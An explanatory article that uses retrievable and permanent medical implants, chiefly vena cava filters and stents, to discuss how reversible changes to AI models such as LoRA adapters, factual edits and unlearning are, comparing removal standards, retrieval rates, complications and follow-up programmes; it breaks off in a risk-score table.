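# Retrievable and permanent implants as a guide to reversible changes in AI systems

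## Removable implants and changes to AI models in basic terms

Some medical implants stay in the body for life, and doctors remove others once they are no longer needed. A well-studied removable implant is the retrievable vena cava filter, a small metal cage that catches blood clots before they reach the lungs. Removable stents, which temporarily hold a duct or vessel open, are another example. Engineers who maintain AI models face a similar choice. They alter a trained model to teach it a task, correct a fact or suppress dangerous knowledge, and may later want to undo some of those changes.

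The question is how much of the design logic of removable implants applies to changes to AI models. That logic is to decide beforehand whether an implant should come out, build it so that it can, and then measure how often and how cleanly it does. Answering the question requires combining the medical and machine learning literatures, which are separate.

### Filters and stents

Blood clots often form in the deep veins of the legs, a condition called deep vein thrombosis. If a piece breaks loose, it travels up the inferior vena cava, the wide vein that carries blood from the lower body to the heart, and from there into the arteries of the lungs. The resulting blockage, a pulmonary embolism, can kill. Doctors usually prevent this with an anticoagulant drug, but some patients cannot take one, for example because they are already bleeding. For them, a doctor can place a filter in the vena cava.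 Most filters are cones of thin metal struts. The doctor inserts the filter folded inside a catheter, and it springs open against the wall of the vein, where it traps large clots while blood flows past. *Inferior Vena Cava Filters* (2019), a review for radiologists, points out that a filter does not treat the clot in the leg or stop it from growing, and that a filter left in place for long can itself cause clotting.

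This mixture of benefit and harm is why doctors want to take filters out again. The PREPIC trial randomised 400 patients with deep vein thrombosis to a permanent filter plus anticoagulants or to anticoagulants alone. Benedetti, Marino and colleagues (2024), in a review also titled *Inferior Vena Cava Filters*, report that 1.1% of the filter group had a pulmonary embolism by day 12, against 4.8% of the others. By two years, 20.8% of the filter group had a new deep vein thrombosis, against 11.6% of the others, and the death rates hardly differed. At eight years the filter group still had fewer pulmonary emboli (6.2% against 15.1%). But a patient who is in danger for only a few weeks after an operation gains little from this later protection and still carries the extra risk of clots in the leg.

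A retrievable filter looks much like a permanent one but has a small hook or loop for removal. To take it out, a doctor usually goes in through the jugular vein in the neck, catches the hook with a wire snare, and slides a sheath over the filter so that its struts fold up and come away from the vein wall. This works only while the snare can reach the hook. *Inferior vena cava filter retrievals, standard and novel techniques* describes how the filter can tilt until its tip rests against the wall, how a cap of tissue can close over the hook, and how the tissue between filter and vein turns mostly fibrous over time.

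A retrievable filter can also stay in permanently. Doctors sometimes call it a temporary filter, but *The Role of IVC Filters in the Management of Acute Pulmonary Embolism* notes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared retrievable filters for permanent placement as well. Some early retrievable models were modified permanent filters; in 2003 the agency approved changes to three permanent filters that let doctors retrieve them through the skin. Benedetti and colleagues also call retrievable filters "optional", which is the better name because the decision to remove them is still open. (Some other writers use "optional" for every filter that is not simply permanent.) The filter should stay if the patient's risk does not pass. It may also stay because nobody went back to remove it. Rezaei-Kalantari, Rotzinger and Qanadli (2022), in *Vena Cava Filters*, describe retrievable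 filters that became permanent inadvertently, and retrieval rates rarely exceed half. A truly temporary filter is attached to a catheter or wire that leads out of the body, and it has to come out within about 30 days.

Implants labelled "permanent" can sometimes be removed. *Forceps retrieval of long-dwelling permanent inferior vena cava filters* (2026) describes patients whose doctors removed five kinds of "permanent" filter using forceps made for other organs. The label reflects what the manufacturer intended and how much the design helps the person removing the filter, not whether removal is physically possible.

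Self-dissolving filters don't need a second procedure to remove them. Shen, Li and Ye (2026), in *Advances in Design and Preparation of Biodegradable Inferior Vena Cava Filters*, describe the most studied material, a polymer called poly(p-dioxanone) that water slowly breaks down. The designers wanted a filter that would hold for five weeks and then fail. In pigs, the polymer kept 79% of its tensile strength through day 35, but only about a fifth by the ninth week. Eight patients have received such a filter in a first human study, and none had an embolism at the five-week check. Because the polymer's chemistry determines when the filter breaks down, doctors can't delay this if the patient's danger lasts longer than expected.

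The convertible filter is an intermediate device that stays in the body but stops filtering once it opens. Either a doctor opens it in a later procedure or a small absorbable part in its centre breaks down. The struts then fall back against the wall of the vein, where tissue covers them.

Stents, which are tubes, often of mesh, that keep a passage open, offer the same options. Cardiologists place metal ones in narrowed coronary arteries and normally leave them there. Urologists place soft plastic ones in the ureter, the duct between kidney and bladder, and later remove them, as gastroenterologists do in the bile duct. Some newer stents dissolve. A metal stent in an artery is hard to remove for much the same reason as an old filter. In pig arteries, *Accuracy of multimodal intravascular imaging in evaluating neointimal tissue in a swine femoropopliteal artery stent model* (2026) distinguishes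 fibrin, a clotting protein, deposited around the stent's struts from more organised tissue already covered by the cells that line blood vessels, by which stage the stent lies inside the wall.

### Weights and four ways of changing them

A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. When someone types a sentence, software turns the text into vectors (lists of numbers) and passes them through a stack of layers. Much of the computation in each layer is multiplying a vector x by a matrix of weights W to get a new vector, Wx. During training, the software sets the weights by making a prediction, measuring the error and shifting each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and it does this an enormous number of times. A fact that the model can recite is not usually stored in a single weight that an engineer could find and delete.

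Full fine-tuning continues the same sort of training on new examples and allows every weight to change. If W₀ is a matrix before fine-tuning and W is the same matrix afterwards, the change is ΔW = W − W₀, which has as many entries as the matrix itself. An engineer who kept W₀ can restore it, but it can't be recovered from W alone, because infinitely many pairs of W₀ and ΔW add up to the same W. Each fully fine-tuned version is also another full-size model to store and run. For GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft used as their example, that means another 175 billion weights per version.

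Their remedy, which they published in 2021 under the name low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves W₀ frozen and trains a small addition beside it:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, called the rank, is small. For example, if W₀ is 4096 by 4096 and r is 8, then A and B each hold 8 × 4096 = 32,768 numbers, or 65,536 in total, while W₀ holds 4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216. Engineers call A and B together an adapter. In this example, the adapter is 1/256 the size of W₀, or 0.39%.

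An adapter that takes up little disk space can still have a large effect. The product BA is a 4096 by 4096 matrix, the same size as W₀, and can shift every entry of W₀. The low rank limits the variety of the change, because A reduces the 4096 numbers of the input to 8, and B has to build the whole adjustment from those 8.

The software can remove the adapter's effect because the formula adds it to the layer's original output. The full output is W₀x + BAx, and the software can compute the two terms separately. If it skips the second term, the output is W₀x, as it was before anyone trained an adapter. *BaLoRA* (2026) uses the same formula and describes the usual starting point, with small random numbers in A and zeros in B, so that BAx is zero until training begins. It also describes merging, in which the engineer adds BA into W₀ to save computation when the model runs. The two are then no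 longer stored separately, so the software can no longer skip the adapter, and the addition introduces some rounding error.

A factual edit has a narrower purpose, which is to change the model's answer to one question, or a few, without changing its other behavior. *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (Luo, Ran and colleagues, 2026) states the requirements formally. The edited model must give the new answer y to the edited question x, and it should give the same answer to rewordings of x. On everything else, its output must equal the base model's. This last requirement is hard to meet, and it also matters for removal, because removing the edit has to remove any side effects too.

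Editing methods differ in where they put the change. Some search for the weights that matter most for the fact and overwrite them. Luo and colleagues instead give each edit its own small LoRA adapter and store a key with it, a vector that represents the question inside the model. The adapter switches on when a new question comes close enough to the stored key; otherwise the model uses only its frozen weights. To cancel an edit, the engineer deletes its key. In one of the few examples they print, the base model placed the star Nu Cancri in the constellation Hydra. The edit corrected the answer to Cancer, and deleting the key changed it back to Hydra. The wrong answer should return, because removing a change restores the earlier state, however good or bad it was.

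Unlearning aims to make a trained model behave as if it had never learned certain material, such as a person's private records, a copyrighted book, or instructions for making a weapon. This material is called the forget set, and the material whose influence should stay is called the retain set. A common approach is to train the model further so that it performs worse on the forget set while its performance on the retain set holds steady. The natural comparison is with a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone, but training a large model this way is usually too expensive.

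Of the four kinds of change, unlearning is the least like an implant. It is more like surgery to remove tissue than surgery to put in a device. The engineer tries to remove the influence of the forget set by altering the weights again, so the removal is itself a change that someone else can try to undo. Such attempts often succeed, since brief further training can bring back supposedly unlearned knowledge.

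### Three standards of clean removal

An engineer who says a change is gone may mean any of several things, some much harder to achieve than others.

The strictest claim is exact restoration, meaning that every weight is bit for bit what it would have been without the change. This is trivial to check against the right file, but an earlier saved copy may not be the right file. Suppose a company fine-tunes its model in January, edits a fact in February, and then wants to remove the January change. The copy saved at New Year lacks both changes. The correct reference is a model with the February edit and no January fine-tuning, and quite possibly nobody ever made one.

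Behavioural restoration requires only that the model's outputs match those of the reference model on the inputs tested. The weights can still differ. For example, doubling every number in A and halving every number in B leaves the product BA unchanged, even though every non-zero entry in both matrices changes. A mismatch in the weights therefore does not prove that removal failed. Behavioural tests are also limited evidence of success, because the model may still differ from the reference model on inputs nobody tested.

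The remaining standard is that no test can find a trace of the change. The examiner may look inside the model or train it further. In a relearning test, for example, the examiner briefly fine-tunes the model on material related to the lost ability and measures how fast the ability returns. If it returns faster than in a model that never had it, some trace of the ability remained, even if every answer looked right before the test. This standard depends on the tests available, so a model that passes now may fail when tests improve. Exact restoration avoids this problem because a file identical to the reference contains nothing for a better test to find.

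Removing a filter does not meet the standard of exact restoration, because the surrounding tissue has responded to weeks or years of contact with the device. *Endovascular management of KILT syndrome and COVID-19-related extensive deep vein thrombosis*, a report of a single difficult case from 2024, describes this response. The doctors examined the fibrous material that came out with the filter and found fragments of the patient's vein in it, with a thickened and scarred wall.

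Hart and Davies (2025), in *IVC Filters in Integrated Acute Pulmonary Embolism Management*, say that little information exists on how the vein looks after a filter is retrieved. They rely on one grading system for X-ray images of the vein, by Li, Galuppo and colleagues (2022). In that study, 97.3% of cases fell into the best grade for narrowing, 1.3% had a narrowing of more than half and 1.3% had a complete blockage. Contrast dye leaked from the vein in 3.6%. These results are reassuring for a doctor, but the best grade covers everything from no narrowing to 50%, so a vein that has lost 40% of its width gets the same grade as an untouched one. The grades rank veins by damage, and even the best grade cannot show that a vein has returned to its former state.

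A removal reported as successful can still leave parts of the implant behind or affect the vein. *Forceps retrieval of long-dwelling permanent inferior vena cava filters* counts a retrieval as technically successful if the doctor removes "the majority of the filter", even if struts that had broken off earlier and grown into the vein wall stay behind. *Effectiveness and Safety of Laser-Assisted Removal of Inferior Vena Cava (IVC) Filters* (2022) reports success in every case, but five patients had a slight narrowing of the vein afterwards, and four of them needed a balloon to widen it. Some of these problems heal with time. In one patient, an X-ray just after removal showed a partial obstruction of the vein, which was gone on a scan two months later.

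Dissolving filters do no better by the strict standard. Shen and colleagues describe a study of 11 pigs in which polymer fragments remained in the vein wall at 32 weeks, surrounded by inflamed tissue, and small pieces had occasionally reached the lungs. In a later trial with 24 pigs, the polymer was completely or almost completely gone by 32 weeks, and the vein looked to the naked eye like the normal vein next to it, except for the metal markers that make the filter visible on X-rays.

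At best, removing a filter achieves something like behavioural restoration. Blood flows normally through the vein, but a pathologist with a microscope could often still tell that a filter had been there. A convertible filter leaves a larger trace, since all its metal stays in place after it stops filtering. Deleting the key in Luo and colleagues' method can have the same result. The edit no longer acts, but the adapter's numbers remain readable in storage unless the engineer deletes the adapter as well.

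Deleting an unmerged adapter leaves the original weights, W₀, exactly as they were, because training never changed them. Removing an implant never restores the body so exactly. Full fine-tuning, unlearning and any edit that overwrites weights do not keep the originals, so unless somebody saved a copy, an engineer who wants to reverse the change is in much the same position as a doctor trying to restore a scarred vein.

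## How often retrievable filters and removable stents are taken out

Doctors succeed in about nine out of ten attempts to remove a vena cava filter. Most retrievable filters in the United States still stay in, because in most patients no one tries to remove them. Published retrieval rates range from a few per cent to more than 90%, and much of that variation comes from differences in what researchers counted.

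### How 92% and 21% can both be true

The 92% comes from an online registry of filter removals run by CIRSE, the European society of interventional radiologists (doctors who operate through blood vessels with X-ray guidance), from December 2010 to June 2012. Lee, Valenti and colleagues (2015) analysed 628 of these cases in *The CIRSE Retrievable IVC Filter Registry*, and doctors got the filter out in 576 of them. Doctors filled in the form on the day of the removal, so patients whose filters nobody tried to remove never entered the registry. The 92% is therefore a technical success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, although Lee and colleagues call it a "retrieval rate".

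The 21% comes from a large community hospital in Michigan, and there the count begins when the filter goes in. *Inferior Vena Cava Filter Retrieval Trends* covers 305 retrievable filters that doctors placed between December 2015 and December 2018. They attempted 60 removals and succeeded in 59. That is a technical success rate of 98%, better than the European figure, at a hospital where about four filters in five stayed in. (The plain share is 59 of 305, or 19%. The 21% is an estimate of the chance of removal within a year, and it allows for deaths and for patients whose follow-up was shorter than that.)

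Reviews that pool data from many hospitals show the same gap. *Systematic review of the use of retrievable inferior vena cava filters* (2011) combined 37 studies with 6,834 patients and found a mean retrieval rate of 34%. None of the studies was randomised, and only 11 followed patients forward instead of using old records. *Utility of Retrievable Inferior Vena Cava Filters* (Jia, Fuller and colleagues, 2018) covered three times as many patients and found a rate of 34.9%. Removal succeeded in 90.7% of the patients who came in for it.

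The largest count comes from the FDA-commissioned SAFE-IVC study. *Postmarketing Surveillance of Inferior Vena Cava Filters Among US Medicare Beneficiaries* (Ferro, Mackel and colleagues, 2024) used claims from Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for people over 65, to follow 270,866 patients who received a first filter between 2013 and 2021. Doctors had removed 15.3% of the filters at a median of 1.2 years and 16.8% at nine years, so a filter still in place after the first year or so will very probably stay there.

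That 15% is too low an estimate for a younger, healthier patient, because the average age in the study was 75 and the count includes filters that nobody meant to remove. The American College of Cardiology's *The SAFE-IVC Study* (2025) also reports that about 14.5% of the patients died within 30 days of the placement, mostly from the bleeding or injuries that had led to the filter. It cites an earlier registry, PRESERVE, in which 54 hospitals removed 49.3% of their retrievable filters within a year. Those were mainly specialised urban hospitals, so that rate is probably too high for ordinary practice.

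A single group of patients can yield several of these figures. *Managing an effective system for retrieving IVC filters* (Matsumoto, Cun and colleagues, 2025) covers 607 retrievable filters that radiologists at Penn Medicine in Philadelphia placed from 2012 to 2023. Doctors removed 260 of them, or 43%. 253 patients died with the filter in, and doctors decided to leave 75 filters in permanently. Without those two groups, the rate is 260 of 279, or 93%. The hospital's own radiologists succeeded in 100% of the 254 removals they attempted.

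| Source | Filters placed | Share of placed filters removed | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | not recorded | unknown | 92% |
| *Inferior Vena Cava Filter Retrieval Trends* | 305 | 19% | 98% |
| Jia and colleagues | 20,319 | 34.9% | 90.7% |
| Ferro and colleagues | 270,866 | 15.3% at a median of 1.2 years | 93.5% |
| Matsumoto and colleagues | 607 | 43% | 100% |

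Specialists mix these figures up too. Matsumoto and colleagues call their 93% comparable to the European registry's 92%, but theirs is a share of eligible patients and the European one is a share of attempts. The Philadelphia figure comparable to the European one is the 100%. *A single center 9-year experience in IVC filter retrieval* (Sheehan, Coppin and colleagues, 2022) reports a "retrieval rate" of 92.5% for a Dublin hospital whose doctors had removed 57% of 343 filters. Leaving out deaths and filters made permanent would give 196 of 199, or 98%, so the 92.5% is presumably also a share of attempts. An AI company that published only the success rate of its attempted removals would give a similarly flattering picture, because the count would leave out temporary changes that everyone had forgotten.

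### What makes a device easy or hard to withdraw

Designers put much of their effort into keeping a retrievable filter upright, so that the snare can reach its hook. *Clinical outcomes of retrievable inferior vena cava filters for venous thromboembolic diseases* compares six models across 80 studies. With standard tools, removal succeeded in 75.6% to 98.4% of attempts, depending on the model and how long the filter had been in place. The Denali, whose lower legs carry anchors that resist movement both up and down the vein, did best. Doctors succeeded in 95.4% of attempts to remove it at two weeks to a month and 97.6% at six to twelve months, so there was no sign that waiting longer lowered the success rate for this model.

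According to the review, anchors on two levels of legs prevent tilting, and the Celect, which has anchors on only one set of legs, tilted far more often. This explanation is plausible, but the data are rough. The pooled tilt rate for the Celect is 31.9% at two weeks to a month and 4.2% at one to three months. Filters do not usually straighten themselves, so the two figures must reflect different groups of patients. Evidence on the ALN, which also has two levels of anchors, conflicts. The review counts it among the models that tilt little, but *Complications Associated With Inferior Vena Cava Filter Retrieval* cites work in which the ALN tilted most and was one of the two models that doctors most often failed to remove. The same paper does support the Denali's good record, at least compared with the Option, another model.

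Filters in general are harder to remove the longer they stay in. In the European registry, successful removals took place after a mean of 85 days and failed attempts after a mean of 145. *Inferior Vena Cava Filter in Cancer-Associated Thrombosis* describes a British registry in which removal succeeded more often when doctors attempted it within nine weeks. After about 210 days, just over 40% of removals need more than the standard snare and sheath, according to *Procedural complications of inferior vena cava filter retrieval, an illustrated review*.

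In its 2013 alert *Retrievable inferior vena cava (IVC) filters*, the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) warned doctors that each model has its own maximum implant duration for safe retrieval, which they should look up in the manufacturer's instructions. It advised them to set a removal date when they place the filter, if they can, and to X-ray the vein with contrast dye immediately before removal, because a filter can become unsafe to remove if it tilts, pierces the vein wall or fills with clot. The agency also asked for reports of filters that doctors could not remove even within the stated period, so it evidently did not regard the limits as guarantees.

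Filters can still be removed after the limit has passed. Specialists can use forceps to dissect the filter's tip out of the tissue, a laser sheath to burn the tissue away, or a loop of wire around the filter's neck or through its struts. *Inferior vena cava filter retrievals using advanced techniques* (2023) pooled 770 such attempts in 758 patients. The filters had been in place for a mean of 602 days, and standard removal had already failed for most of them, but 92.6% of the attempts succeeded. The laser worked in 98.8% of attempts, forceps in 95.5% and wire loops in 86.0%. The success rate for filters of the "permanent" type was 96.4%, although *Forceps retrieval of long-dwelling permanent inferior vena cava filters* reports a lower rate, 88.2%, for forceps alone.

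These results come from hospitals experienced enough to publish on difficult removals, and their patients were 46 on average, almost thirty years younger than the Medicare patients. A few patients still need surgery. *Laparoscopic removal of retrievable inferior vena cava filters* describes 28 who had keyhole operations, 23 of them after failed attempts through a vein. Their filters had been in for only 4.6 months on average, so removal can be difficult even after a short dwell time.

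Tissue growth also makes stents hard to remove. In a bile duct, tissue grows through the gaps in a bare metal mesh and fixes the stent in place. *Interventional radiology in the management of benign biliary stenoses, biliary leaks* explains that manufacturers therefore made covered metal stents for patients with non-cancerous narrowing who need a stent only temporarily. Wagh, Chavalitdhamrong and colleagues (2013), in *Effectiveness and Safety of Endoscopic Treatment of Benign Biliary Strictures*, left a fully covered stent in 23 patients for six months and then removed all 23. The cover protects the sides of the stent better than its ends. de Pretis, Santaera and colleagues (2025), in *Fully-covered metal stent removal failure in case of non-malignant biliary strictures*, studied stents that doctors could not withdraw because tissue had grown over the far end. They tested putting a second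 covered stent inside the first as a remedy.

### The risks of leaving a filter in and of taking it out

Among the Medicare patients whose filters stayed in, Ferro and colleagues found deep vein thrombosis in 9.2% and a clot in the vena cava in 2.2%. Within 30 days of a removal attempt, 0.7% of patients had died and 1.4% had a filter-related complication. Removal is probably the safer choice for many patients, but these figures do not prove it, because the clots accumulated over as long as nine years and the removal complications over only one month. The patients who kept their filters were also older and sicker, and most had already had a clot before receiving one.

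In the Michigan series, half of all complications in patients with retrievable filters appeared within three months of placement. The median time to removal was four months, well after the 29 to 54 days that an FDA decision analysis supports. Patients whose filters were removed had fewer complications than the rest (12% against 17%), but in a group this small the difference could easily be due to chance.

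Jia and colleagues report that filters tilted in 7.7% of patients, pierced the vein wall in 5.4%, moved in 1.4% and broke in 0.5%. Despite the filter, 2.1% of patients had a pulmonary embolism.

For patients who can take an anticoagulant, adding a filter brings little benefit to offset these risks. The randomised PREPIC2 trial (2015), which the American College of Cardiology article summarises, compared a retrievable filter plus an anticoagulant with the anticoagulant alone. At three months, when the protocol required filter removal, the two groups had similar rates of embolism and death.

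Making a filter removable may add some risk. *Inferior Vena Cava Filter in Cancer-Associated Thrombosis* cites an analysis of adverse events in 1,057 patients from the FDA's database. Retrievable models accounted for 86.8% of the cases but only about 75% of filters. Their most frequent problem was fracture. In Michigan, patients with retrievable filters also had more complications than patients with permanent ones (17% versus 11%). Neither comparison isolates the effect of removability, because doctors choose the two types for different patients and trying to remove a filter can cause further complications.

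Difficult removals can themselves cause harm. Of the 758 patients in *Inferior vena cava filter retrievals using advanced techniques*, 21 (2.8%) had a major complication. Six developed a clot in the vena cava, three bled heavily behind the abdominal cavity, and three had struts travel to other parts of the body, including the heart and a lung artery. Nobody died from the procedure. The reviewers could count complications only from each patient's last attempt, so these figures leave out harm from earlier failed attempts. *Rigid forceps and excimer laser use for complex inferior cava filter retrieval* mentions a patient who lost kidney tissue after a doctor pulled out a filter whose tip had pierced the artery to the kidney.

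### Why filters stay in

In the 2018 review 13,224 filters stayed in, although doctors had originally meant more than 85% of all the filters to be temporary. Jia and colleagues found a stated reason for 5,308 of the filters that stayed:

| Reason | Share of filters with a stated reason |
|---|---|
| Permanent from the start | 21.2% |
| Patient died | 19.4% |
| Patient still needed protection | 19.0% |
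| Removal failed | 13.7% |
| Lost to follow-up | 13.0% |
| Care discontinued | 4.4% |
| Physician oversight | 4.0% |
| Patient too ill | 2.8% |
| Patient refused | 2.4% |

The top three reasons account for about 60% of the filters, and none is a failure of the system. Roughly another fifth stayed in because the patient or the doctor dropped out of the process.

However, the table overstates the importance of failed removal. Of the 7,820 patients who came in for removal, 7,095 had a successful one. The remaining 725 match the number of failures behind the table's 13.7%, so the studies accounted for every failed attempt but gave no reason for some 7,900 other filters. Failed removals make up 5.5% of all the filters left in. Nobody knows how the unexplained filters would divide among the remaining reasons, but a hospital that has lost touch with a patient has difficulty recording why the filter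 is still there, so loss to follow-up is probably more common than the table suggests.

The Michigan data support that suspicion. Of the 305 patients with retrievable filters, 168 later went back on an anticoagulant, which usually means that the filter is no longer needed. Doctors removed the filter from 49 of them. Most of the other 119 probably no longer needed theirs, though the records rarely showed whether the doctor had meant it to be temporary.

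Whether a filter is removed depends partly on who is responsible for the patient afterwards. Rezaei-Kalantari and colleagues call lack of follow-up the main obstacle to removal and say the problem is worse when the doctor who placed the filter does not have to follow the patient. *What Happens To Removable Vena Cava Filters?* (Pierson, 2007) discusses a study of 413 injured patients at several trauma centres, where doctors attempted 116 removals and completed 91. Hospitals that made the placing department responsible for follow-up lost track of fewer patients.

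Access to care also affects removal. *Study Reveals Disconnect in Medical Device Use* (Mitchell, 2024) reports that, in the Medicare data, doctors were less likely to remove the filter if the patient was Black or had a low income, and more likely to remove it if a large teaching hospital had placed it. Black patients also had more filter-related complications.

### What retrieval programmes achieve

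The programme in Philadelphia tracks its patients in a spreadsheet. When a radiologist places a filter, the hospital automatically books a clinic visit for three months later and posts the patient a letter with the date. If the patient misses the visit, an assistant telephones and then writes again. If the patient still needs the filter, a physician assistant checks the medical record at least once a quarter. Each case stays open until the filter comes out, the doctors declare it permanent or the patient dies. After 12 years, Matsumoto and colleagues had lost track of nine of the 607 patients and knew what had happened to 98.5% of the filters. They had no comparison group, so they cannot say how many more removals the programme produced.

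In *Establishment of an inferior vena cava filter retrieval program*, Gill, Ferral and Fairchild (2025) compared retrieval rates before and after their hospital in New Orleans started a similar programme in April 2020, with a clinic visit 8 to 12 weeks after placement. The rate rose from 33.3% of eligible patients to 51.8%, a difference that just reached statistical significance (P = 0.047).

The removal rate here also depends on the denominator. Gill and colleagues excluded patients who died within six months and filters that doctors had classed as permanent. As a share of all filters placed, removals rose from 30.8% before the programme to 39.3% after it began, a difference that chance could easily explain (P = 0.27). Doctors classed eight filters as permanent after the programme began and none before. Including those eight in the eligible group lowers the later rate to 44 of 93, or 47%.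 Deciding that a filter should stay is a proper result of follow-up, but here it reduced the denominator only in the later period.

The retrieval rate rose from 37.5% to 61.3% in patients who had not been injured, but hardly changed in trauma patients, from 4 of 16 (25%) to 6 of 23 (26.1%). Clinic attendance likewise rose clearly in the first group and changed little in the second. Gill and colleagues conclude that pressing trauma patients to keep appointments may not work, and suggest removing more filters before patients go home. Half of their trauma patients stayed in hospital for more than three weeks, so there was often time to do this.

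An earlier study suggests this could work. Parsons, Polewski and colleagues, in *Does Timing of Inferior Vena Cava Filter Retrieval Planning Impact Retrieval Rates?*, found that doctors removed more filters when removal was part of the discharge plan than when staff tracked patients afterwards. Doctors at their hospital removed 66% of trauma patients' filters and 30% of medical patients', so whatever went wrong with trauma patients in New Orleans does not happen everywhere.

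In one study cited by the American College of Cardiology article, simple reminders in the electronic medical record nearly doubled the retrieval rate. The New Orleans programme also had an unplanned benefit, as 32 patients from other hospitals came in with old filters. These had been in place for eight years on average, and doctors removed 17 of the filters.

### Forgotten stents

Urologists have a similar problem with the soft stents they leave in the ureter. The stent often has to stay for only a couple of weeks, but the patient feels better and delays or forgets the appointment to remove it. *Smartphone-based stent tracking application for prevention of forgotten ureteral double-J stents* (Ulker, Atalay and colleagues, 2019) puts the share of stents that patients keep too long or forget at about 12%. Minerals from the urine build up on the stent while it stays in. In one series the paper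 cites, 9.2% of stents had a crust when doctors removed them within six weeks, 47.5% at six to twelve weeks and 76.3% after that.

Some stents are left in for years. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Forgotten ureteral stents*, gathered 1,292 cases in which the stent had been in place for a mean of 33.5 months and a maximum of 32 years. They attribute 83.9% of the cases to patients' poor compliance, forgetfulness or misunderstanding. That seems a little unfair to the patients. In *Retained ureteral stents, an avoidable source of morbidity*, 35.1% of the patients were unaware of the stent or of the need to return, and 12.3% thought it would last a lifetime. Someone should have explained to them that it had to be removed. Nine patients in that series (7.9%) lost a kidney.

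Written registers have worked poorly. Ulker and colleagues describe a card system that missed 5.9% of stents at the outset and had no record of removal for a quarter of patients, and a logbook that left 22.4% of patients unaccounted for. Computer databases did better, and one cut the share of overdue stents from 12.5% to 1.2%. In their own trial, a smartphone app tracked the stents of 44 patients, and another 43 received only an appointment card. About a quarter of each group missed the appointment. Staff telephoned those in the app group the same day, and all of them came in within days, whereas three of the card patients had still not returned after six weeks. The trial was not randomised, and because nobody telephoned the card group for six weeks, the difference mostly reflects the effect of the telephone calls.

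*Comprehensive survey on urological stent practices by the European Association of Urology* found that nearly half of the urologists who answered had no structured reminder or alert system. Gastroenterologists also need such systems for bile-duct stents, and *Implementation of an Electronic Endoscopic Stent Register in a District General Hospital* (Abdelwahed, Ganesh and McNally, 2026) describes one that a Scottish hospital set up.

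A different approach is to make removal easy enough for patients to do themselves. Some ureteral stents have a string that hangs outside the body. In *Evaluating the Efficacy and Safety of Patient "Virtual" Self-Removal of Ureteric Stents*, 99 of 112 patients pulled out their own stents at home and confirmed it by email. The stents had been in for a median of four days. Nobody has to remember to remove stents and filters that dissolve.

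### Whether removability leads doctors to place more filters

A doctor who expects to remove a filter in a month may place one in a patient who would never have received a permanent filter. Critics of retrievable filters say that this happened often and that most of the filters were not removed, so many patients ended up with a permanent implant for a weak reason.

The clearest evidence comes from a single trauma centre that began using retrievable filters in August 2002. *Retrievable vena cava filters for preventing pulmonary embolism in trauma patients* (Antevil, Sise and colleagues, 2006) compared about 5,000 patients before that date with about 5,000 after it. Filter placement tripled, from 1.1% of patients to 3.2%. The new device probably caused the increase, since the two groups were close in time and almost equal in size. Doctors could confirm removing only 21% of the retrievable filters.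 The rate of pulmonary embolism was 0.2% in both periods, though embolism was so rare that the study could have missed a small benefit.

Yunus, Tariq and colleagues (2008), in *Changes in inferior vena cava filter placement over the past decade*, found that filter placements at another centre rose sixfold, from 76 in 1995 to 470 in 2005. A smaller share went to patients with an absolute need, and more went to patients with a relative need or none yet. Doctors retrieved 2.4% of the potentially removable filters. But Yunus and colleagues note that, over the same decade, doctors were also diagnosing more clots and using slimmer devices that were easier to insert.

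National data partly support the critics' charge. *Increasing Use of Vena Cava Filters for Prevention of Pulmonary Embolism* (Stein, Matta and Hull, 2011) examined US hospital discharges from 1979 to 2006. After retrievable filters arrived, use grew fastest among patients who were at risk but had no clot. However, use in that group was already growing with permanent filters, so the retrievable ones seem to have sped up an existing trend.

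Kuban, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Changes in inferior vena cava filter placement and retrieval practice patterns*, counted 181,260 filters in Florida and California. Placements peaked in 2010, the year of the FDA's first safety warning, and fell every year after that. The reasons for placement also became stronger. The share of filter patients who had both a fresh leg clot and an embolism rose from 11.8% to 17.6%, and the share who had a clot and could not take an anticoagulant rose from 11.9% to 17.0%. Nationally, the share of filters placed for a documented clot rose from 70.8% in 2005 to 82.2% in 2019, according to a study that Hart and Davies cite. Retrievable filters remained on the market throughout. A removable design may encourage doctors to use a device more freely, but a public warning about leaving it in can make them more cautious again.

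The warnings had much less effect on removal. Kuban and colleagues estimate that doctors were still retrieving fewer than 6% of filters in 2014. Among Medicare patients, placements fell from 44,680 in 2013 to 19,501 in 2021, while removals held steady at about 4,000 a year. The number of filters left in patients each year dropped from roughly 40,000 to 15,000, entirely because doctors placed fewer of them.

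## Deciding in advance whether, when and by whom a change is removed

Many retrievable filters stay in partly because nobody decided, when placing them, when they should come out and who would arrange it. The FDA's *Removing Retrievable Inferior Vena Cava Filters* (2014), an update of its 2010 warning, advises doctors to consider removal as soon as the patient no longer needs protection. It also cites a calculation by FDA staff that removal becomes the better choice between 29 and 54 days after placement. The same calculation, with different inputs, gives a removal date for a temporary change to an AI model.

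### The FDA's calculation for filters

*Decision analysis of retrievable inferior vena cava filters* (2013) considers patients who have not had a pulmonary embolism but are at high risk of one for a limited time, for example after a serious injury or an orthopaedic operation. Morales, Li and colleagues used 19 papers, including the PREPIC trial, to estimate how often each kind of harm occurs in the first 30 days, from 30 days to six months, and from six months to two years. Two vascular surgeons and an interventional radiologist gave each harm a weight from 0 (no harm) to 10 (death). Multiplying the weight by the number of cases gives a risk score in points.

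| Event | Weight | Cases per 100 patients, first 30 days | Cases per 100 patients, months 1 to 6 | Points, first 30 days | Points, months 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | 8 | −4 | −1 | −32 | −8 |
| Deep vein thrombosis | 5 | 0.27 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 6.75 |
| Blocked vena cava | 5 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| Filter or fragment carried away in the blood | 8 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 4.40 |
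| Pierced vein wall | 6 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 1.80 |
| Filter shifts position | 3 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 2.25 |
| Filter breaks | 4 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.40 |

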